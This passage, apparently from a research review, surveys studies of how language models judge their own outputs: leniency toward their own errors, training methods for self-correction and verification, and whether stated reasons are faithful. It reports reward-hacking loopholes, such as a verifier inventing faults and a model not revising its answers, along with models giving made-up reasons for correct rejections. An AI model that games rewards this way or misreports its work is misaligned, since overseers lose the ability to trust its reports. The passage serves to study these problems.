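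*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with six models that answer questions about sound recordings. The models wrote 3,872 chains of reasoning, in which 41% of the steps were wrong, and then marked the steps in their own and one another's chains. Four of the six did worse on their own work. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best at marking overall. The other two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own work.

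Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with their own style of reasoning may have helped those two models, and that the other four may make the same mistakes in both roles. Differences in how hard the errors were to spot could produce much of the same pattern. A strong model's errors are likely to be subtler than those of the weaker models it is compared with, while a weak model's are likely to be more obvious than those of stronger models. Phi-4-Multimodal was weak at both answering the questions and marking. The score also combined missed errors with false alarms, so a model that scored lower on its own work was not necessarily more lenient with it.

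### Six models judging one another's errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, adjusted for differences in difficulty. They had six open models, all much smaller than frontier systems, answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, which produced 122,364 verdicts. Each evaluator worked in a fresh run and saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but was not told which model had written the answer.

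A statistical model then separated three influences on the verdicts: how readily each evaluator accepts wrong answers in general, how readily evaluators in general accept each generator's errors, and how much more readily an evaluator accepts an error it made itself. In the example of models A and B, the difference between the generators would explain everything, and the third influence would be zero. In the experiment, all six AI models still accepted their own errors more readily after adjustment for the first two influences.

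The researchers reported the size of the effect as an odds ratio, with estimates ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The odds of acceptance are the chance that an evaluator accepts an answer divided by the chance that it rejects it, so an acceptance rate of 20% means odds of 20/80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 8.53 would raise those odds to 2.13, an acceptance rate of 68%. The table shows how these two ratios would change different starting acceptance rates.

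| Acceptance rate for another model's error | Rate for the evaluator's own error, odds ratio 2.32 | Rate for the evaluator's own error, odds ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

These conversions apply to a single question. The statistical model gives each question its own baseline, which usually produces larger odds ratios than comparing overall acceptance rates. The researchers also measured the effect in percentage points in a smaller sample of 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. The evaluators accepted their own wrong answers 6 to 36 points more often than other models' wrong answers, about 18 points on average. For MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio, the difference was 13 points.

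In the smaller sample, the models also favoured their own right answers, accepting them on average about 10 points more often than other models' right answers. Their preference for their own answers was about 7 points stronger when the answers were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 12 points. This difference was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B, but for two of the six models the preference was slightly stronger when the answers were right.

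A preference of this kind weakens selection even though it reduces false rejections. Suppose an evaluator accepts 70% of other models' right answers and 50% of their wrong ones. With the average preferences added, it accepts about 80% of its own right answers and 68% of its own wrong ones. The ratio of the two rates, which determines how much selection improves the odds of a correct answer, falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

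The evaluators in this study were poor judges. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, their average accuracy was between 52% and 60% on the five datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested five of the models on everyday images, where they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often than on medical images. The study is good evidence of an own-error effect in small models reading medical images, but the effect could be much smaller in a frontier model checking a calculation.

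Phi-4-Multimodal was tested in both this study and the audio one. It was better at marking its own audio reasoning than other models' reasoning, but its odds ratio on medical images was 2.37. The tasks differ, so the results don't directly conflict, but they show why a model's good score at judging its own work cannot rule out extra leniency towards its own errors.

### Changing only the apparent author

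The evaluators in the medical experiment were given only the image, the question and the answer. If two models had given the same wrong answer in the same words, the evaluator's prompts would have been identical, so the own-error effect must have come from the content or wording of the answers. To test whether a model also responds to authorship itself, testers have to keep the text the same and change who appears to have written it.

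Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran this kind of test mainly on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either shown or replaced with "xx". This prompt also included advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers invented this adviser and made its advice agree with the first answer, disagree with it or stay blank.

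Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. When the advice contradicted its answer, it changed a visible answer 39.2% of the time and a hidden one 85.0% of the time. Seeing its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

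The researchers then told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma departed from the first answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. If a rational judge treated the two sources differently, it would give more weight to the other model's answer, because that answer is separate evidence about the city, whereas Gemma could work out its own answer again from the question.

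Gemma might have been copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. To check, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma gave a different answer 74.5% of the time when shown the wrong answer and 8.8% of the time when shown its real one, so it was clearly using the question. But picking an even number is much easier than recalling a latitude, so this test can't rule out some copying on questions where the model is unsure.

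Gemma could also have relied more on text in the prompt than on facts stored in its weights. Kumaran and colleagues therefore invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained the facts needed to check the first answer as well as the answer itself. Gemma still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

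GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their visible answers. But Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify given the adviser's stated accuracy. So a model that is reluctant to change its answer when left alone can still change it too readily when someone objects.

The experiment measured whether models kept their answers, not whether they were right to, and it did not ask for reasons. But if a model kept an answer because it was shown as the model's own, and then defended it with accurate facts about the city, its reason would be correct but unfaithful.

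Other studies have found that how well models catch errors depends on who appears to have written the work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), as described in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), documented a "self-correction blind spot", in which models correct errors from outside sources but fail to correct identical errors in their own outputs. *Self-Attribution Bias* also found that models were worse at telling good code patches from bad ones when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation.

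### Ignorance, familiarity and commitment

These results have three plausible explanations. The evaluator may miss the error because it lacks the knowledge or skill that the generator lacked (shared ignorance). It may favour answers worded the way it would word them, whether or not they are right (familiarity). Or it may stand by an answer because the answer appears as its own earlier contribution (commitment). All three may operate at once, but they predict different results.

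| Test | Shared ignorance | Familiarity | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh run judges its model's own error, with the author hidden | More lenient | More lenient | No effect |
| The same, after someone rewords the answer without changing its meaning | More lenient | Little or no effect | No effect |
| The same text appears as the model's own work or as another's | No effect | No effect | More lenient when it appears as its own |

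The medical experiment corresponds to the first row, so commitment cannot explain its odds ratios. Jin and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism, and that shared blind spots, answer style or other properties of the models may contribute.

Their follow-up tests suggest that the models didn't know the right answers. They took about 1,500 wrong answers and asked the model that gave each one to answer the question again without seeing its first attempt. The second answer was right only 8% of the time. In 76% of cases it repeated the original error or was compatible with it, and in the other 16% it was wrong in a different way or unclear. Because the model had not seen its first answer, neither the wording of that answer nor any attachment to it could have caused the repeated errors.

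The researchers also tested checking an answer by having the model answer again and comparing the two answers. Depending on the dataset, this method accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, while an evaluator that saw the answer and judged it directly accepted between 68% and 76%. Reading the proposed answer therefore helped the models reject some errors that they would have repeated if they had answered again.

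In another test, the researchers used the disagreement between an accepted answer and a new one to write a narrow question about the image. If the two answers placed a finding on opposite sides, for example, the question could be which side it was on. A new run of the same model answered this question from the image without seeing either answer, and its response decided whether the accepted answer stood. This overturned 24% of the false acceptances and 12% of the correct ones. The weights therefore held some information that the models had not used when they judged the whole answer.

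Earlier research also examined the role of familiarity in self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. According to Khullar and colleagues, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and found a link between recognising it and preferring it. They also describe work by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who traced the preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model.

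A strong model may prefer its own outputs because they are better, rather than because it is biased. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only on tasks with an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tasks and, in Khullar and colleagues' summary, found that self-preference causes misjudgements disproportionately when the evaluating model is wrong. A lack of knowledge would produce the same result even without bias, because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to mistake its own wrong answer for the better one.

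The medical models' preference for their own right answers is ambiguous for a similar reason. The models may favor familiar wording, or they may favor these answers because they already treat them as correct. The rewording test in the second row of the table would separate the two explanations. None of the experiments described here included that test, so familiarity remains the explanation with the least direct support.

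The evidence for commitment comes from experiments that correspond to the third row. Gemma's tendency to keep its answer disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Neither ignorance nor familiar wording would explain that change. The self-correction blind spot also suggests that ignorance doesn't explain the errors involved, since a model that corrects an error in someone else's text evidently has the knowledge to correct it.

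The distinction matters for getting a model to reject more of its own errors. Having the model judge its output in a fresh run removes the earlier turn, which is the main source of commitment. But the model still has the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote the output, and the style is still familiar to it.

A lenient evaluator can also keep an error in place when its verdict feeds into the next attempt. Jin and colleagues ran their models through five rounds of answering, judging and revising. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but approved by the evaluator, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When a fuller version of the narrow visual check replaced the ordinary verdict, accuracy ended at 41.3%, which avoided the loss but barely improved on the first answers.

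## Experiments that train a model to reject its own work

Running an evaluator afresh doesn't change its weights, but training can. The main experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, software gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can be based on correct answers, correct verdicts or accurate criticism, and a model that learns to produce one of these does not automatically learn to produce the others.

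### Training on second attempts

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train Google's Gemini models to improve on their own first answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When the researchers told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a rewrite, accuracy fell to 41.4%.

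Training the model to imitate examples of successful repairs helped little. It got better at fixing a stored set of old mistakes but worse at fixing its current ones, which had changed during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in another way. The model learned to give its best first answer and then leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as looking for errors does.

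SCoRe has two stages. The first stage rewards only the model's second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so it can raise its reward only by making useful changes. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one, α(r₂ − r₁), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, a second answer that corrects an error gets 3, one that keeps a right answer gets 1, one that stays wrong gets 0, and one that replaces a right answer with a wrong one gets −2.

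After SCoRe training, the model got 60.0% of mathematics problems right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, and corrected a wrong answer on 5.8%, up from 4.6%. On a programming test, most of the improvement came from corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems, while changes from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

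SCoRe also did better than majority voting alone when both used the same number of solutions. Voting on 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, correcting each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

The trained model does not identify the errors it corrects. In one example, it had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7, and its first solution wrongly gave the remainder of 4 × 6 × 8 as 1. Its second solution replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying and reached the right answer, 3, without mentioning the earlier mistake.

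Later methods train models more directly to judge their own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternates between training a model to answer and training it to judge the answers it has just produced. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a generator to revise its work using a verifier's feedback, and reports that the generator's first attempts also improve, even without a verifier. But *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training on final answers made models better at telling whether their final answers were right, while their checking of the individual steps could get worse.

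### Recoverability

A model builds on whatever it has already written, so if it misreads a condition early in a solution, it may write pages of reasoning based on that mistake. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to discard a bad step before continuing from it, a method they call Self-Step Rejection. Each candidate step is the next stretch of reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens long, rather than a whole answer.

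The method depends on recoverability, V(q, p), which is the probability that the model, with its weights frozen, will reach the right final answer to a problem q if it continues from the reasoning written so far, p. Software estimates this probability by having the model finish the solution many times and counting the right answers.

Rejecting steps is useful if it leaves the model in a better position than taking whatever step comes first. Writing p + s for the text after adding a step s, the condition is

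average V(q, p + s) over accepted steps > average V(q, p + s) over all sampled steps

Suppose four in five possible next steps leave a 90% chance of success and the rest leave a 40% chance, for an average of 80%. An evaluator that rejects half of the bad steps and none of the good ones raises the average chance of success among accepted steps to 84%. Rejecting the same number of steps at random would keep the average at 80%.

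Both averages are for the same problem at the same point in the solution, so an evaluator that has only learned to recognise hard problems fails the condition. It can't tell which next step is better, even if it predicts success well across a whole test.

### Labelling bad steps

It is hard to find bad steps by measuring recoverability before and after each one, because most steps change it very little. In a solution by Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recoverability fell by an average of about 0.05 per step. Reliably detecting a change that small takes about 1,600 completions at each end of the step. With 16 completions, the estimated change has a standard error of up to 0.18, much larger than the change itself. Across three models, 16 completions were enough to detect between 2.3% and 24.0% of the changes from one point to the next.

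Estimated recoverability in the same solution fell from 0.891 to 0.188 overall, although no single step produced a statistically clear fall. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare each point with the start of the solution and set a threshold 30% below the starting value. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch, the threshold is 56%.

Software works through a solution in order and estimates recoverability after each step from 8, 12 or 16 completions, using more when the estimate is close to the threshold. If recoverability stays clearly above the threshold, the step is labelled "accept". The first step that leaves it clearly below is labelled "reject". Unclear steps get no label. Labelling stops after the rejected step, because later steps may be sound and score low only because of the earlier mistake. When the researchers also labelled every later step below the threshold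 as bad, Qwen3-14B's final accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 64.6% for the full method.

The labels are still rough. "Clearly" means by more than one standard error, a lenient standard, so some labels will be wrong. Because the decline builds up over several steps, the rejected step may only have pushed the total past the threshold after an earlier step did more harm. The label also contains no information about what went wrong.

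Sampling another step helps only if some alternatives are better. In one test, the researchers sampled 27 next steps from the same point in a solution. Their median recoverability was 0.938, and only two were at 0.5 or below. Across the five test sets, between 6.0% and 11.5% of steps were significantly worse than the best alternative, depending on the model. A good evaluator should therefore accept most steps and reject a few.

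### A gate with a limited budget

The evaluator, which Xiong and colleagues call a gate, is a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. They are off while the model writes and on while it judges. To judge a new step, the model reads the problem, the accepted reasoning and the step. The gate's score is the probability of a plus sign relative to a minus sign as the next token.

Training used the labels first, then pairs of good and bad steps from the same point in a solution. In a final phase of reinforcement learning, the model produced eight complete solutions to each problem, and training favoured the gate's decisions in solutions that ended with the right answer. Leaving out the paired comparisons cut Qwen3-14B's final accuracy to 58.5%, and leaving out the reinforcement learning cut it to 60.0%.

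If a step scores above a fixed threshold, the software keeps it. Otherwise the software deletes it and the model writes another from the same point. After eight failed attempts at one point, the software keeps the highest-scoring one, and after twelve rejections on one problem it stops checking steps. Qwen3-14B rejected 21% of its steps and reached the twelve-rejection limit on 3% of problems.

Results were about the same for step-length limits between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but with limits of 256 or 512 tokens, accuracy was no better than without a gate. The gate seems to work only on long stretches of reasoning, so its rejections do not identify a particular faulty line.

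### Accuracy and cost

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 293 contest mathematics problems from five sets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five sets and, in brackets, the number of generated tokens relative to a single ordinary solution.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary solution | 54.5% (1.00) | 25.1% (1.00) | 56.7% (1.00) |
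| Random rejection of steps | 54.5% (1.14) | 20.9% (1.26) | 60.3% (1.14) |
| Self-Step Rejection | 64.6% (1.21) | 30.5% (1.40) | 66.8% (1.28) |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 62.4% (8.11) | 30.2% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |
| Model chooses among its eight solutions | 65.1% (8.24) | 13.6% (8.27) | 70.5% (7.40) |

The comparison with random rejection is the best evidence that the gate separates good steps from bad. Qwen3-14B gained nothing from replacing steps at random but ten points from replacing the ones the gate rejected. Its accepted steps also had an average recoverability 0.121 higher than that of all sampled steps, so the condition held. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, random rejection added 3.6 points, so perhaps 6.5 of its ten-point gain came from choosing the right steps to reject.

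The gate also did better than a similar accept-or-retry method from *LATTS* (2025), which uses a separate verifier. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the LATTS method scored 56.2% with Qwen3-14B and slightly below a single ordinary solution with the other two models. An evaluator that shares weights with the generator can evidently still be useful, provided that its training includes the generator's own failures.

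Voting was still more accurate for gpt-oss-20b, by 3.8 points, though it used nearly six times as many tokens. The two methods were almost equally accurate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The 2.2-point lead over voting with Qwen3-14B is also uncertain, because three of the five sets have only 30 to 33 problems each. Every set counts equally, so one more right answer in a small set raises the average by over half a point.

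Self-Step Rejection runs much faster than majority voting but takes a long time to train. With Qwen3-14B, a pass through the test problems took 1.26 hours, compared with 8.81 hours for majority voting and 1.09 hours for single solutions. Training took about 200 hours per model, as long as 23 passes of majority voting. A developer would need to solve thousands of problems with the same model before the time saved over majority voting made up for the training time.

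The rejected steps were not always false. On a problem about counting ways to fill a grid with digits, Qwen3-14B rejected a step that added a condition the problem didn't set, that the digits in each column of a block must differ. It later rejected a step that restated the problem as one of matching items in two groups but didn't produce the count. The researchers' summary of that step shows no error, but the gate's training encouraged it to reject steps that were unlikely to lead to the right answer, whether or not they contained a mistake.

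### Choosing among eight finished solutions

In the last row of the table, an untrained model reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the others, rather than the one it judges best. The method comes from *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023). It is a way of taking a majority vote when answers don't match word for word. Chen and colleagues chose it because they expected agreement to be easier to judge than quality. In their tests on mathematics, it came within about a point of ordinary voting.

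The Llama model's choices were right 13.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Choosing one of the eight solutions at random would have given about the same accuracy as a single solution, 25.1%, and taking the most common answer gave 30.2%. Chen and colleagues had already seen accuracy on school mathematics fall when they raised the number of candidates from eight to sixteen, and suggested that long prompts and poor counting were to blame. The same may have happened here, since eight solutions from a reasoning model make a very long prompt.

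The Llama model's failure shows that giving a model its own candidates can be worse than not letting it choose at all. It doesn't show that the model was unable to recognise a good solution, because nobody asked it to. For the other two models, the same instruction worked about as well as a vote or slightly better.

### Rewarding accurate criticism

Self-Step Rejection needs problems whose final answers a program can check. A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, and a wrong proof can end with a true statement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and to criticise them. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

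Training began with the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof, followed by a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, so it received half the maximum reward for giving a fatally flawed proof 0.5.

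This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof the right score gets full marks even if it has invented the faults in its analysis. To close it, the researchers trained another evaluator, the meta-verifier, to check whether the named faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts' ratings of earlier analyses served as its training data. The verifier's reward then became

score accuracy × meta-verifier's rating

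so an analysis containing only invented faults should earn nothing, however accurate its score. (A further factor requires the response to follow the set format.) The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward, so an independent check might have found a smaller improvement.

The accuracy of the scores did not change. The verifier became better at explaining its verdicts without becoming better at reaching them.

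The meta-verifier also looks only for invented faults. It is instructed to treat an analysis that finds no faults as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. Inventing a fault lowers the analysis's rating, but the verifier is penalized for overlooking one only if that makes its score for the proof wrong.

### How honest self-assessment pays

The proof writer's training uses both evaluators. The model writes a proof and then an assessment of it, with a score. The verifier scores the proof, the meta-verifier rates the assessment, and the reward is

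0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × rating of the assessment)

The table works this out for several cases, assuming that the verifier scores the proof correctly and the meta-verifier follows its instructions.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Scores it 1 | 1.00 |
| Rigorous | Scores it 0, citing invented faults | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Scores it 0.5, naming the errors | 0.62 |
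| Minor errors | Scores it 1, naming none | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Scores it 0, naming real faults | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Scores it 0, citing invented faults | 0.00 |
| Fatally flawed | Scores it 1 | 0.00 |

The model gets the most reward for a given proof by assessing it honestly. A better proof gets more reward, so the model does best when it finds and fixes its own errors before finishing.

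In practice, this training measures honesty as agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses an error and scores the proof 1, a model that reports the error and gives itself 0 receives a reward of at most 0.76, while one that overlooks it receives 1. Each round of training also started the proof writer from the verifier's weights. The method therefore has no way to correct a misconception they share, and could reinforce it.

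Shao and colleagues tested the model's self-assessment on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In each of 32 separate runs per problem, the model revised its proof up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself a perfect score. The proofs it scored highest were significantly better than the average across runs. But the final verifier graded the proofs, so the result partly measures how well the model had learned that verifier's standards.

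Human markers graded the competition proofs. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, starting each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revising the best proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. The scores show that the whole system can produce sound proofs, but not how much rejecting bad ones helped, because the generator had also improved. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs, but they give no figure.

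### Whether better reasons bring better verdicts

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding a model for its verdicts alone with rewarding it for both verdicts and reasons. The researchers collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems, and experts marked each proof as valid or invalid and noted every error. The researchers first tested how often current models reject invalid proofs for the right reason. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for a reason that matched the experts' notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

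Kong and colleagues then used two methods to train a 35-billion-parameter open model as an evaluator, and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reason | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Rewarding the model's reasons led it to reject more invalid proofs without rejecting more valid ones. But the test was small, and the advantage over rewarding verdicts alone was fewer than five proofs. Shao and colleagues saw no change in verdicts from a similar reward, so it is still unclear whether training a model to give better reasons also improves its decisions.

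The study also shows that repeated checking can add little. After further training on more examples, the evaluator missed 23% of invalid proofs in a single check. When the researchers had it check each proof eight times and accept only proofs that passed every check, it still missed 15%. If the checks had been independent, almost no invalid proof would have passed all eight, so the evaluator must have missed most of the same errors every time. DeepSeekMath-V2's rule that a proof must pass 64 checks could have the same weakness.

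### Correct reasons and actual reasons

Self-Step Rejection improves the model's decisions but gives no reasons for them. The gate outputs a single number, and the paper's descriptions of rejected steps are the researchers' summaries. Asking the model afterwards why it rejected a step wouldn't help much, because the software switches the gate off whenever the model writes, so the explanation would come from a model without the weights that produced the rejection.

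DeepSeekMath-V2 gives its reasons before its score, so a fault it names could influence the score. But the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. A model that chose a low score from a general impression of the proof, then found a real fault to cite, would earn the same reward as one that scored the proof low because of that fault. The meta-verifier can only check that the listed faults would justify the score. Shao and colleagues call an analysis faithful when the faults it names are really there. In this report's terms, that makes the analysis correct but doesn't show whether it is faithful.

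Neither study tests the trained ability outside mathematics. Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on about a thousand contest problems with checkable answers and tested it on more contest problems. Shao and colleagues had no answers to match, so they used scores from mathematicians, who largely agree on what makes a proof valid. *To Mix or To Merge* provides tentative evidence of wider transfer. A model trained to use software tools checked reasoning steps better than models trained in other single domains. The researchers credit the feedback it received after each action, which a model criticising its own essay does not get.

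For tasks like essays, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes using a judge's opinion to reward critiques for identifying a real weakness, getting the writer to act on it, and improving the aspect criticised. This reward links a criticism to its effect more closely than DeepSeekMath-V2's does, although the effect is a revision rather than a decision to reject the draft. Because the judge decides what counts as a real weakness, a critic could learn the judge's mistakes along with its standards.

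## Tests of whether the stated reason affects the decision

An experimenter can test whether a stated reason affected a verdict by changing the factor the reason cites and asking the system again. A simpler check is whether the reason is true.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, check its own answers to 200 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 200 competition mathematics problems (AIME). A stronger model then judged the checks, counting a rejection as valid only if the answer was wrong and GPT-4o-mini had identified the exact error.

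On the science questions, GPT-4o-mini rejected 75 wrong answers and identified the error in 19 of them. On the mathematics problems, it rejected 117 and identified the error in 30. About three quarters of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong reason. Liu and colleagues call this a "lucky catch". At least 117 of the 200 mathematics answers were wrong, so a rejection with an invented reason was more likely than not to be correct.

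New instructions made little difference to how often the model gave a valid reason for a correct rejection. When the researchers told it to accept an answer only if every part had positive support, the share rose from 25% to 27% on science and from 26% to 29% on mathematics. When they told it to reject only what it could contradict, the shares fell to 21% and 23%.

The study's main experiments suggest how a model can reach a verdict without finding the error. Eight commercial models checked claims about clinical trials, tables and charts. The researchers wrote some false claims in which the most prominent part was true and the error was in a less obvious part. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of ordinary false claims about charts but only 61% of these. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 93% to 88%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models tend to check the most prominent part of a claim and stop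 there. A model that does this could reject a wrong answer because of something prominent but harmless, and then give that as its reason.

GPT-4o-mini's rate is a poor guide to current models. In the proof-marking study by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave a reason that matched the experts' notes in about three quarters of its correct rejections, though that study used different tasks and marking.

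Even a good evaluator will give mostly false reasons for rejection if few enough of the candidates it judges are bad. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of bad candidates and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 30 of every 100 candidates are bad, it rejects 24 bad ones and 7 good ones, so 77% of its rejections point to a real error. If only one in 100 is bad, the same evaluator's share drops to about 7%.

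*Beyond Compilation* (2026) found this pattern when GPT-5.2 judged translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language that proof-checking software can read. When GPT-5.2 judged the researchers' own translation system, 53 of its 64 rejections pointed to real errors, compared with 3 of 29 for translations by Claude Opus 5.5 and 1 of 25 for those by GPT-6 Astra. Real errors fell much more than the false rejection rate changed. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected an estimated 8% of translations from the researchers' system and at least 11% to 12% of those from the other two models. The judge and the generators were different models here, but the same arithmetic applies to self-critique. As a model's drafts improve, a growing share of the defects it reports will be imaginary unless its false rejections also fall.

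### Supplying the missing fact

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests one kind of reason, where a model says it rejected a candidate because the candidate's description lacks a particular fact. The test is to add the fact and ask the model again.

In one case, the question was which film's director died later, that of *The Hole* (1960) or that of *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, received short profiles of six films and chose E, *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked which option it had ruled out, it named A, *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to A's profile saying that the director had died in 2010. The sentence came from another film's profile, with the title changed. It was not true of *The Hole in the Wall*, but it did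 not need to be, because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

Adding any sentence to a profile might change the model's choice, so Rastogi also tried an unrelated sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football. Rastogi then tried both sentences in the profile of an option that the model had never mentioned.

| Sentence added | Profile edited | Model's choice |
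|---|---|---|
| None | None | E |
| Director's death | A, the rejected rival | A |
| Chilean football | A, the rejected rival | E |
| Director's death | C, never mentioned | E |
| Chilean football | C, never mentioned | E |

Only adding the missing fact to the profile that the model had complained about changed its choice. The model cited the new sentence as its reason for choosing A. By this test, the stated reason had some effect on the decision, but it led to a poor choice. The question named only one of the six options, *Nootrukku Nooru*, and the model switched from it to a film that the question had not asked about.

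The models answered each new question in a fresh run, without their earlier answer or reason. With greedy decoding and no edits, they repeated their original choice in all 1,264 cases.

In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models rejected a rival for lacking something in 20.8% of cases when the prompt did not ask for such a reason and in 72.5% when it did. Asking did not improve accuracy, which was about 68% either way. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained that fact. Adding it again could not show whether its absence had affected the decision, so the main experiment used only rejections in which the fact was absent.

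### A small effect and a stronger rival

The largest run had three parts. In the first, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose among four options per question. In the second, the same models chose among six options, and in the third, three other models chose among four. The first number in each cell below is the number of cases in which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited option, and the second is the number in which only the second edit did. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons.

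| Edits compared | First models, four options | First models, six options | Other models, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact or unrelated sentence, at the rejected rival | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.0) |
| Named fact or unrelated sentence, at an unmentioned option | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) |
| Unrelated sentence, at the rival or at an unmentioned option | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.0) |

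The first cell has the best evidence that stated reasons matter. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the result held when Rastogi left out each of the three models in turn. But the effect was uncommon. The sentence about the named fact and the sentence about something else had different effects in only 32 of roughly 380 usable cases, or about 8%.

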